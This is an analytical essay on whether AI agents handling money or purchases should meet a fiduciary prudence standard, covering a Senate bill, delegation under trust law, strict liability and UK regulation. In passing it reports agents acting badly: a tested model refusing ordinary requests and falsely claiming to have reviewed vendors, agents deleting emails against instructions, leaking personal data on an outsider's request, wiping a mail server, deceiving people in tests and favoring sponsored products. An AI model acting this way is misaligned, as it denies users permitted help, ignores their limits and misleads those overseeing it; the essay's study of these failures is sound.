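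Judging only the agent's decisions has a weakness. Lange points out that a developer can correct an assistant's behavior and still have a financial interest in keeping users engaged, which will affect the developer's next decision too. An investment agent might research every trade properly and still favor the reasonable options that earn its developer the most. Reviewers who checked each trade for care would find nothing wrong. A prudence standard for agents would therefore need a separate check on loyalty that extends to the developer and the deployer.

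### The AI AGENT Act

*Law-Following AI* observes that modern law always directs its commands at human beings, even when it protects animals. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, departs from this at least in its wording, which says that the software itself "shall act with the care, skill, and diligence" of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a like position and under similar circumstances. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released the text as a discussion draft for comment on June 29, 2026, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21.

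The draft covers "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. Online shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can qualify. The draft could therefore cover an agent that manages someone's savings through a very popular finance app, but it probably would not cover one that trades for a pension committee through a specialist broker.

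The prudence clause resembles ERISA's, but its hypothetical person need not be familiar with the work, so it is less clear whom the agent has to match. Other clauses require the agent to protect the user's data, keep records of its actions, and get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another agent. The user's agent may not cause reasonably foreseeable harm or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. No contract or user consent can waive these duties.

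A loyalty clause also forbids actions that benefit "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense. The wording is odd, because the company behind the software is the one that profits from a bad purchase. Steering users to the company's own overpriced products would probably still go against their reasonable expectations. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, makes the aim clear. It describes the duties as "fiduciary-like" and explains that the bill would allow commissions from sellers only if the agent does not subordinate the user's interests.

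The draft makes an agent's provider answerable for the agent. The provider is anyone who operates or offers the agent, including people who run one only for themselves, and is usually the deployer. Providers must register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and maintain "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply. The draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider when the violations form "a pattern or practice".

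This leaves a gap when an agent makes a single careless purchase. The agent would have breached its duty, but software cannot pay a fine, and a provider with reasonable measures in place may not have violated anything. The draft is not entirely consistent, since another clause requires the FTC to write rules for deregistering providers whose agent "has violated" the duties, with no mention of a pattern. The summary from Warner's office, however, refers to repeat violations. On the more natural reading, the bill applies a prudence standard to the agent's conduct but holds the provider mainly to a standard of supervision.

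The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Users could file complaints with the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. The draft overrides state law only where the two conflict, so a user might still have a claim under state law.

A provider can also seek certification. The FTC may recognize independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically check that agents meet them. Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies, which is weaker protection than a conclusive safe harbor. No single provider or platform may own the certifier or supply most of its revenue, but all of that revenue could still come from fees paid by the companies it certifies. The presumption also shifts attention away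 from individual decisions, since certification shows that an agent met the standards at its last test. A reviewer who suspects that the agent made a particular purchase carelessly would need evidence about that purchase to overcome the presumption.

The bill seems to have changed little between June and July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced version as containing the prudent-person duty, the ban on waivers, the presumption from certification and the per-user penalties, all of which were in the draft. The official record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

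Even if Congress passed the draft Act, it would not settle who bears a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The Act does not allocate that cost among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider. It would set up a working group on harms from agents' mistakes, but the group's task would be to protect businesses and the government.

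### Goodman's doubts about auditing

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent has met such duties. Goodman thinks it is reasonable to demand records of an agent's goals and how it carried them out, because they might reveal that it was secretly working for the platform. But Goodman also thinks that reliable accounts of why an agent acted do not exist yet, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them.

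The agent also has to work out what the user wants, which is difficult because people shop with price, quality, status and ethics in mind, and these often conflict. If an agent buys the platform's own brand, it may have made a plausible mistake about the user's preferences, which would be a question of care, or it may have favored the platform, which would be a question of loyalty. The purchase looks the same in both cases. A human trustee's financial interests often help a court tell the two apart. With an agent, a reviewer would need to know how the developer and deployer make their money and whether this influenced the agent's training or instructions.

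Goodman does not consider these problems fatal, because a legal requirement can push companies to develop the missing technology if regulators are strong enough. But the bill relies heavily on the FTC, and Goodman expects the agency to be more political after *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies.

### Testing the duties: Loyal Agent Evals

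In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tried to turn such duties into tests. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work, and Greenwood reported results in April 2026. The tests are based on a model contract in which the agent's provider accepts fiduciary duties. The contract lists duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, as well as a duty to carry out the user's requests. A second file sets the agent's limits, such as a $200 maximum per purchase and a list of approved sellers. Greenwood found no commitment to fiduciary duties in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

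The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Greenwood put the duties and limits into the instructions of gpt-4o-mini, a small and by then rather old OpenAI model, and collected its replies. Seven rule-based scorers checked the replies for specific behaviors, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, then compared each reply with a description of what a compliant agent should do.

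| What the test checked | Scenarios where the check counted | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with the expected behavior, judged by gpt-4o | 47 | 40 |
| Giving the user a chance to confirm or correct | 47 | 47 |
| Loyalty: commissions did not influence the recommendation | 3 | 3 |
| Respect for websites' machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Putting the law before company policy | 3 | 3 |
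| Dealing properly with another party's fiduciary | 1 | 1 |
| Care | No separate check | No separate result |

All seven failures were consumer scenarios in which the model refused a request that Greenwood thought it should have fulfilled. When asked to recommend a restaurant, it said it could only deal with approved vendors. It gave a similar reason for refusing to estimate the price of a used Honda Civic. Greenwood suggests that instructions full of warnings made the model too cautious.

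The results provide very little evidence about loyalty, which only three scenarios tested, and even less about care. Greenwood acknowledges that the test does not yet score care separately and that the overall judgment covers it only in part. In one reply that passed, a user had asked for the best 65-inch television under $1,500, and the model listed three, saying it had done so after "reviewing options from approved vendors". Greenwood was testing a prompted model without the usual components of a working agent, so there was probably no review. A pension committee that claimed to have reviewed funds it had never looked at would have failed the most basic test of prudence, but none of the scorers checked whether the model had reviewed anything.

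In the scenario closest to a test of care, a user asked for a credit report on a man named John Doe to give to a bank, and the model refused on privacy grounds. Greenwood counted this as a failure because the expected response was to produce the report carefully, citing sources and marking unverified data. But a model with no access to credit records could not have produced an honest report, so refusing was arguably the prudent choice, even if the model gave the wrong reason.

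The perfect confirmation score is also less impressive than it looks, because the scorer passed replies that involved no transaction, including the one about the Honda. Greenwood had fixed this kind of error in other scorers. For example, the loyalty scorer had passed scenarios with no conflict of interest in an earlier run, and the revised version marks them as not applicable.

Greenwood also acknowledges that the scenarios are handpicked, and that nobody has measured how much the judging model's scores vary or whether it shares blind spots with the model it judges. The test does not cover long interactions or attempts to manipulate the agent, and a perfect score would not prove that an agent had met any legal duty. So far, the test is mainly useful for showing that some duties, such as asking before buying, translate easily into tests of visible behavior. Investigating before recommending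 is much harder to test because most of the evidence is outside the reply.

### Seeing the process and having a standard for it

An agent's decisions can be judged for prudence only if its process is observable. Scalia's trustee, who picks sound investments by prayer or astrology, might place the same order as one who studied them for a month. For human fiduciaries, documents and testimony usually reveal the difference. For an AI agent, a reviewer would need to know what information it retrieved and whether that information affected the purchase. A log of the agent's actions may show what it retrieved. It is harder to establish whether the information affected the purchase, and how far the agent's written reasoning can be trusted on this point is disputed. A reviewer might also rerun the agent with a higher fee in the data and see whether it still buys the fund. No court can do this with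 a human committee, and it works for an agent only if the deployer has kept the same model and the original inputs.

The reviewer also needs a standard to compare the process with. If an agent read 20 fund prospectuses before buying, that might be more than a careful person would read and far less than another agent could read in the same few minutes. Even with a complete and accurate log, the reviewer would have to decide whether the agent should have matched the careful person or the other agent.

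## The view that the duty belongs to whoever delegates to the agent

A court could examine the person or firm that put an AI agent to work instead of deciding how careful the agent was. On this view, a trustee who lets an AI agent invest a family trust still owes the duty of prudence. The court asks whether the trustee chose the agent sensibly, gave it suitable instructions and kept checking on it.

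The main argument for this view is practical. Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that a beneficiary cannot sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person, and could not collect money from it, because it has no assets. It also has no licence for a regulator to revoke. Kolt adds in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that penalties deter people because people value their money, freedom and reputation, and AI agents do not value these things by default. Developers could try to build an agent that cared about its own money, but it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A penalty therefore has to fall on a person or a company to deter carelessness.

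Courts have also long judged people by how they rely on others, including the fiduciaries in *Howard v. Shay* who trusted an accounting firm's valuation. Companies that blame their software may get little sympathy. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, recount a Canadian case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. In 2024, the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a legal agent could eventually give companies the protection from liability that Air Canada wanted.

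### Section 9 of UPIA

Trust law used to discourage delegation. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* said trustees should not delegate acts they could reasonably be expected to perform themselves, and its commentary said investing was generally such an act. The third *Restatement* relaxed this rule in 1992, and UPIA followed two years later. Section 9 of UPIA lets a trustee delegate investment and management functions. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting terms that suit the trust, and periodically reviewing the agent's work.

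The Ohio Court of Appeals set out these requirements in *O'Neill v. O'Neill* (2006). A year earlier, a Pennsylvania court explained in *In re Estate of Cooper* that trustees who meet them "shall not be responsible for the investment decisions or actions of the investment agent". If a well-chosen and properly supervised manager makes a careless trade, the beneficiary cannot recover the loss from the trustee.

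Palkowski's case for extending section 9 to AI rests partly on gaps in the law. The Act does not define "agent", and Palkowski found no state or federal statute that bars AI systems from the role. Courts in delegation cases have focused more on what the trustee did than on the agent's credentials or methods. But those courts were considering human managers and investment firms, so their silence about software is weak evidence that they would accept it.

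To select an AI system carefully, a trustee would have to examine its track record, data sources, risk controls and possible conflicts of interest. If a vendor supplies the system, the trustee should also assess the vendor. Palkowski concedes that a trustee may struggle to show careful selection when nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions. The system's track record may also be less informative than a human manager's, because the vendor can replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name.

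Setting the terms means deciding which assets the agent may trade, how much risk it may take and how much cash it must keep available. Palkowski would have the trustee keep control of major decisions, such as changing the trust's investment objectives. But no set of instructions covers everything. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when another service would have cost $75. The law would probably treat the expense as authorized, because a reasonable person could have understood the instruction as allowing it. An instruction to "invest conservatively" leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

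An agent may not follow even a clear instruction. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a Meta security researcher who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. A prudent trustee would therefore want the broker's system to reject forbidden trades, so that the limits hold even if the agent ignores them. The terms should also specify whether the agent may pass work to other agents. Kolt notes that under ordinary agency law, a human agent can usually do so only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

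Periodic review covers investment results, compliance with the limits, unusual behavior and changes to the software. Palkowski thinks trustees must also be able to intervene, and cites a Massachusetts decision that trustees need not follow the investment advice they receive. A trustee can decline an adviser's recommendation before any money moves, but an AI agent may already have made the trade, so the trustee needs a way to stop the agent quickly and, where possible, reverse what it has done.

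### Who answers to the beneficiary

Section 9 also requires the agent to use reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation. By accepting the work, the agent submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. These rules make it fair to protect careful trustees, because a beneficiary who cannot sue the trustee can still sue the agent. But if the agent is a computer program, there is nobody to sue. The beneficiary would bear a loss caused by an error that would be careless in a human agent, provided that the trustee had selected, instructed and reviewed the program properly.

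Palkowski does not resolve this problem. The article treats AI as an agent under section 9 but also calls it a tool for which the trustee remains responsible. A trustee who uses a tool such as a spreadsheet has not delegated anything. If an AI agent is a tool in the same sense, its trades are the trustee's own, and section 9 offers no protection. The court would ask whether the trustee had investigated each investment with reasonable care, which would be hard to show if the program had been trading unattended.

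The most sensible reading is that the agent is the company providing the investment service, since a company can accept a delegation, owe a duty of care and pay damages. General agency law also supports this reading. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to be an individual, an organization, a government body or another entity with legal capacity. The trustee would then be delegating to a firm that uses AI, much as trustees already delegate to firms that employ analysts.

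This works less well when a trustee subscribes to a general-purpose AI agent and connects it to a brokerage account. The company selling the agent may never have agreed to manage anyone's money, and Desai and Riedl expect terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as other software terms do. UPIA's drafters wrote in their comments on human managers that a trustee could not prudently sign a management agreement that leaves the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. A trustee who accepts equally broad terms from a software company may therefore have breached section 9 before the agent makes any trades and, if so, would lose that section's protection.

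Under ERISA, plan trustees are generally protected from liability for an investment manager's decisions, but only if the manager is a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company and acknowledges in writing that it is a fiduciary. Software cannot meet either requirement, so a pension plan that wants this protection has to find a qualified firm willing to take responsibility for the agent's decisions. Trustees under UPIA could insist on the same written commitment, although the Act does not expressly require it.

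### Developers and deployers as fiduciaries

The delegation model assumes that one person delegates on behalf of another. Someone who asks a finance app to manage their own savings is both the delegator and the beneficiary, so there is no trustee to supervise the agent for them. A fiduciary duty can protect this person only if it falls on the companies behind the app.

In a brief that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose making both developers and deployers fiduciaries when an agent under their control acts with a user's delegated authority. They doubt that courts would create such a duty, because under agency law the principal is expected to directly control the agent's actions. They want Congress to create it, starting with fields such as finance and health care. ERISA would be the model, since it makes a company a fiduciary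 only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions.

Under the proposal, the companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. They could not steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything except carrying out the user's instructions. For some high-stakes actions or sensitive fields, they would also need the user's agreement before the agent acts.

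These are mainly duties of loyalty. A company could disclose every commission and protect every piece of data while running an agent that never reads a fund's fee schedule. Congress would have to add a duty of prudence to cover that case. The consent requirement could also be awkward for investing. The brief rejects a general rule requiring human approval for everything because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but it names financial services as a field where consent might be necessary. If a law required consent for every trade, an investment agent could do little more than make recommendations.

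Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think private lawsuits would be enough to enforce the duty. Users may never learn that an agent steered them to a worse product, and each person's loss may be too small to justify a suit. The brief therefore also recommends that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. These reports would help the regulator find patterns, but would not by themselves compensate anyone.

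### When reliance becomes abdication

Company directors face a similar problem when they rely on AI. Under the business judgment rule, US courts generally do not second-guess directors who acted in good faith and with reasonable care. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that this deference assumes the directors exercised judgment, and that the rule protects "abdication" if they merely accept the output of a system they neither understand nor supervise. Courts have already criticized boards for relying on financial advisers with conflicts of interest without questioning them properly, and Montagnani and Passador expect courts to view reliance on AI systems similarly.

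They also fear that companies will satisfy AI rules on paper without anyone thinking harder about the decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires extensive documentation and human oversight of high-risk systems. More convincing evidence of careful thought would include records of the board's deliberations, procedures for investigating strange outputs and notes of when directors disagreed with the system. But as AI becomes standard for analyzing risk, directors who refuse to use it may also be failing to take enough care.

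Montagnani and Passador would preserve deference only where AI informs human judgment without replacing it. Section 9 lets a trustee delegate investment decisions, so that test cannot apply to every trade, but it does fit the decisions the trustee keeps. Suppose an agent moves a third of a trust into long-term bonds. If the trustee asks why, finds that the agent was wrong about when the beneficiary would need the money, and changes its instructions, the trustee has exercised judgment. A trustee who renews the agent every year because its monthly report shows no errors probably has not.

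### What securities regulators say

US securities regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, discussed the risks of agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's AI section, FINRA's *GenAI*, says existing rules still apply when firms use AI, including Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. It warns that agents might exceed their authority, lack specialist knowledge or pursue badly designed goals that hurt investors. FINRA suggests that firms test AI systems, log prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used and when. For agents, it suggests that firms also consider where a human needs to be involved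 and how to restrict what the agent can do.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, senior FINRA official Greg Ruppert acknowledged that agents may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes, but he said the post created no new requirements. At the time, some brokerage firms were beginning to explore agents that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes clear limits on an agent's authority, strong logging and audits as emerging baseline expectations.

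The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates larger investment advisers, has been less specific. In 2023 it proposed a rule that would have made firms eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in AI and similar tools, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In October 2026, The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* reported that the agency's investment management director had told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) found that few firms had clear policies on human oversight. Vendors have started to offer guidance of their own. *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) describes one company's list of nine questions for advisers to ask their AI suppliers.

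Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports a reminder from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents. This makes it harder for executives to treat an agent's mistakes as nobody's fault. Neither the British reminder nor FINRA's guidance settles whether a client can recover the loss from one careless trade by an agent that the firm supervised well.

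### Supervising a system without checking every decision

The obvious objection is that a person who could check every decision would not need the agent. Kolt quotes the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them. An AI agent may act too quickly for a person to follow, or in ways nobody expected. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it might make similar mistakes, and people might trust the pair too much.

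The difficulty is much older than AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1968 that people hire agents for their specialized knowledge and so can never fully check their work. Trust law allows for this. Section 9 requires periodic review, but a trustee who hires a human manager does not have to repeat the manager's research on every stock. It would be strange to require more of a trustee because the manager uses software. The trustee can instead test how the system behaves, restrict what it can do and look for signs of trouble.

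Desai and Riedl think software is easier to control than people in some respects. An employee can conceal a trade, but developers can make a program report every trade automatically. An agent also usually has to place orders by sending requests to another program through an application programming interface (API), and that program can refuse them. A broker's system could block any order above $10,000 or for a fund that charges more than 0.5 percent a year. These controls work even if the agent is dishonest or has poor judgment. They cannot ensure that it chooses carefully among the investments they allow, so the trustee also needs to test its choices.

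Before giving the agent real money, a trustee or an independent tester could present it with invented funds, some of which disclose a high fee only in a footnote, and count how often it identifies the fee. Tests can also show whether an agent stays within its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report of August 2026 in which agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. The trustee should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model, because earlier results may no longer be reliable.

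Once the agent is trading, a reviewer can examine a random sample of its decisions. The reviewer will need some idea of what a careful decision looks like, so this approach still requires a prudence standard for the agent itself. The reviewer applies that standard to the sample to judge how well all of the agent's decisions are supervised.

Sampling finds common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 trades a year and a reviewer checks 60 at random. If 5 percent of the trades are careless, the reviewer has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only one trade in 1,000 is careless, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The agent would still make about ten careless trades a year, and one of them could lose a lot of money. A trustee who had followed section 9 would not be liable for that loss, so the beneficiary could recover it only if a company had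 accepted responsibility for the agent's trades.

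## The view that results or strict liability should govern instead

Even a well-supervised agent will make some careless trades, and a client who loses money on one may have nobody to sue. Under strict liability, the company running the agent would have to pay once the client proved that the agent caused the loss. A court would not need to reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

A results or strict liability standard is attractive if the record of an agent's process is unreliable. When a pension committee produces a careful memo, the effort of writing it is some evidence of thought. An AI agent can write an equally careful memo for every trade in seconds, including trades it made for reasons other than those in the memo. Making the company pay for every loss gives it a reason to prevent losses rather than just improve its paperwork.

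Strict liability can take several forms. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes a US doctrine that makes people pay for foreseeable harm from unusually dangerous activities even if they took reasonable care. It also suggests that courts could extend to AI agents the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. That rule is strict only toward the employer, because someone must still show that the employee did wrong. If a firm had to pay for its agent's careless trades however well it supervised the agent, a court would still need a standard of care for the trades, which the more radical proposal would drop altogether.

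### Care on each act and the number of acts

Steven Shavell gave the best-known economic argument for strict liability, which is that courts in negligence cases examine how carefully someone acted but rarely how often. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra distance puts pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the choice of route negligent. If drivers had to pay for every injury they caused, this driver would take the long route only if the view was worth more than the added risk.

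The number of acts matters more when software performs them. Suppose a company's agent moves clients' cash between savings accounts to earn better interest. If no one checks the account details, 2 transfers in 10,000 go to the wrong account, and each error costs a client $50,000. The expected loss is $10 per transfer. A $1 check halves the error rate, which cuts the expected loss to $5. The company will make the check under either rule. Under negligence, a court would probably find it careless not to spend $1 to avoid an expected loss of $5, and under strict liability the check saves the company an average of $5 in damages.

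The company will make a different number of transfers under each of the two rules. Suppose that 200,000 possible transfers a year would each earn the company $8 after it pays for the check, and another 800,000 would each earn $3. Assume for simplicity that these earnings are the whole benefit of the transfers.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers the company makes | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
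| Benefit | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected loss from errors | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Who bears the loss | Clients | The company |
| Benefit minus loss | –$1.0 million | +$0.6 million |

Under negligence, the company makes every transfer that earns it anything, because it took proper care and so owes nothing for the remaining errors. Under strict liability, it gives up the transfers that earn $3 and cost $5 in expected damages. A reviewer who examined any one of those 800,000 transfers would find that the company had made the right check. A firm that paid employees to make transfers by hand might never have offered them, because the wages would have cost more than $3 per transfer.

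The argument is weaker for clients than for pedestrians, because a client who understood the error rate could refuse the service, while a pedestrian cannot opt out of other people's driving. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) accordingly treats liability to people who chose to rely on an agent separately from liability to outsiders. But many clients won't know the error rate. A court applying UPIA could also consider the overall strategy rather than the single transfer, and constant trading for tiny gains may be a bad strategy.

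The law professor Gabriel Weil applied similar reasoning to advanced AI in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. Weil argues that some harms will come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A court could not then name a reasonable precaution the developer had failed to take, even if the developer should not have released the system at all.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system despite a serious remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan also found no case in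 which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

This is a good answer for a single large decision, such as releasing a model. It does less to control the number of transfers, because a court that accepts the service as reasonable is unlikely to decide that 200,000 transfers a year are acceptable but a million are too many.

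### Whether AI agents can meet fiduciary duties at all

Another objection is that AI agents cannot yet do what fiduciary law requires, so clients who expect them to will be misled. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) use "Agent" with a capital letter for the legal role of acting for another person. They see three problems with giving that role to software.

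One problem is identifying the parties. A human agent usually acts for a known principal, but an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user who gives it instructions. None of the companies clearly fits the legal role of Agent, and the user cannot see or change most of what they do.

The second problem is that, according to Cheong and colleagues, AI agents fail all four of the main duties in agency law:

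- **Loyalty.** Companies can build their own interests into an agent through training and hidden instructions. In a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Outsiders can also take control. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.
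- **Disclosure.** An agent may be unable to report accurately on itself. One said it had deleted some names from its memory when they were still in its current session. Agents also underestimate what a task will cost, and the amount of computation on the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs.
- **Care.** Licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes help courts decide what a competent broker would do, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents. Their performance is also inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 leading agents and found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not produced similar gains in reliability. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email.
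- **Obedience.** Agents miss instructions when a task has many constraints, and sometimes follow harmful instructions they should refuse. They also struggle to verify who is instructing them. In one experiment, a false display name was enough to obtain administrator access.

The third problem is accountability. Penalties do not deter software, and a client may be unable to show which company caused a failure, because poor testing, a risk the developer knew about or a deliberate compromise could all produce the same bad result. Cheong and colleagues also doubt that the employer rule fits, because courts decide whether an employee was acting within the job partly by looking for personal motives, which AI agents do not have.

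They propose strict liability only for defined categories of harm. For other cases, they suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. They also want logs that show how each company influenced the agent, and clear warnings from companies that their agents are not fiduciaries.

Their evidence is a good reason to be careful about hiring an AI agent, but it does not show that care is the wrong test. An agent that wipes a mail server to delete one email plainly fails a test of care, and a court could rule that it does. The lack of a professional baseline is a more serious objection. Some of the other evidence may soon be out of date, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, but better models will not remove the conflicts of interest, which come from how companies make money.

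### The Consumer Duty

A regulator can consider results without making firms cover every loss. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tries to do this through its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) lists three general rules under the duty, which require firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA also expects good outcomes in the design of products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support.

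Outcomes across many customers can reveal problems that no single customer's file would show. Suppose an agent chooses funds for 10,000 people, and those who know least about investing pay twice as much in fees as others with similar needs. Each purchase might look reasonable on its own, but the pattern would need an explanation.

The FCA does not plan to write extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that FCA official Jessica Rusu had confirmed the Consumer Duty and the rules holding senior managers responsible would apply to AI agents. The regulator was less sure what the duty would require. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the FCA planned to consider what "good outcomes" might mean when customers delegate decisions and cannot easily tell whether their agents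 are serving them.

In *The Mills Review*, a report the FCA's board requested, Mills (2026) concluded in July that the outcomes-based framework "remains sound". But Mills warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as agents act more independently, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. In the review's consumer research, about 26 percent of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few understood that formal routes to redress would not apply.

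In October the FCA became more specific, publishing examples of good and poor practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that firms should be ready to prove how they meet the regulator's expectations. In November the FCA published a page on AI agents. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm is also responsible for agents supplied by another company. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator also believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

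Much of this is about process. Whether harm was foreseeable depends on what the firm could have known beforehand, and a firm must help customers pursue their objectives, not guarantee that they achieve them. In its rulebook, the FCA also interprets the duty by what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business. A customer who understood the risks of a share fund would have no grounds for complaint merely because they lost money in a crash. Bad outcomes can lead the regulator to investigate, but it will then examine the firm's foresight and controls, much as a US court does.

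### Telling harm from bad luck

Strict liability for all investment losses would make managers insure their clients against the market. Suppose a manager looks after $1 billion and charges 0.5 percent a year, or $5 million. If the market falls 20 percent, the clients lose $200 million, or forty years of fees. Because the manager would have to pay for the losses while the clients kept the gains, the manager would be safest buying short-term government debt for everyone, including a 25-year-old saving for retirement. Some managers might refuse the work, as Justice Putnam feared. Savers who want a guarantee can already buy one, usually by accepting a lower expected return, and strict liability would impose that choice on everyone.

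Limiting liability to losses caused by the agent, rather than the market, would require a court to decide what the client should have held instead of, say, a portfolio that fell by 15 percent. The court could ask what a prudent investor would have bought, which brings back the prudence standard, or compare the portfolio with an index, which leads to the same dispute about benchmarks as in the Intel case. Returns are also noisy, so a few bad years may be weak evidence about the agent.

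Ramakrishnan also objects that a company under strict liability pays for all the harm its system causes but receives only part of the benefit. In the cash-transfer example, the company received the whole benefit as earnings. If a transfer that earned the company $3 also produced $6 of value for people who paid nothing for it, the total benefit of $9 would exceed the $5 expected loss, but the company would still have a reason to stop.

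Strict liability also deters less well when losses could exceed a company's assets. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs thousands of copies of an agent that might all make the same mistake at once. The company would be bankrupt whether its clients lost $100 million or $500 million, so strict liability gives it little reason to take precautions that would only reduce the loss from $500 million to $100 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in such cases, because a company that takes those precautions may avoid liability altogether. Compulsory insurance could reduce the problem, since the insurer would pay more for the larger loss.

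These objections are much weaker when the loss is plain. If an agent sends a client's savings to a stranger's account or places the same order twice by mistake, the error is obvious regardless of how the market performed. The case for strict liability is strongest for such errors, because the company can count them, insure against them and include the cost in its fee. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise argue that different uses and harms of AI call for different liability rules.

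Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard even for clear malfunctions but make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that resembled a crime, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge might also require the company to prove it had been careful. Injured people would avoid much of the cost of investigating a developer's methods, but a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could still avoid paying. In the transfer example, the clients would bear the loss from errors that those precautions didn't prevent.

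Results do not reliably show whether an agent used poor judgment. Suppose an agent puts half a retiree's savings into one company's shares after reading a single news story, and the shares fall. A careful agent might have lost money too, on a different investment. A court can tell the careless agent from the careful one only by examining what each knew and how it decided.

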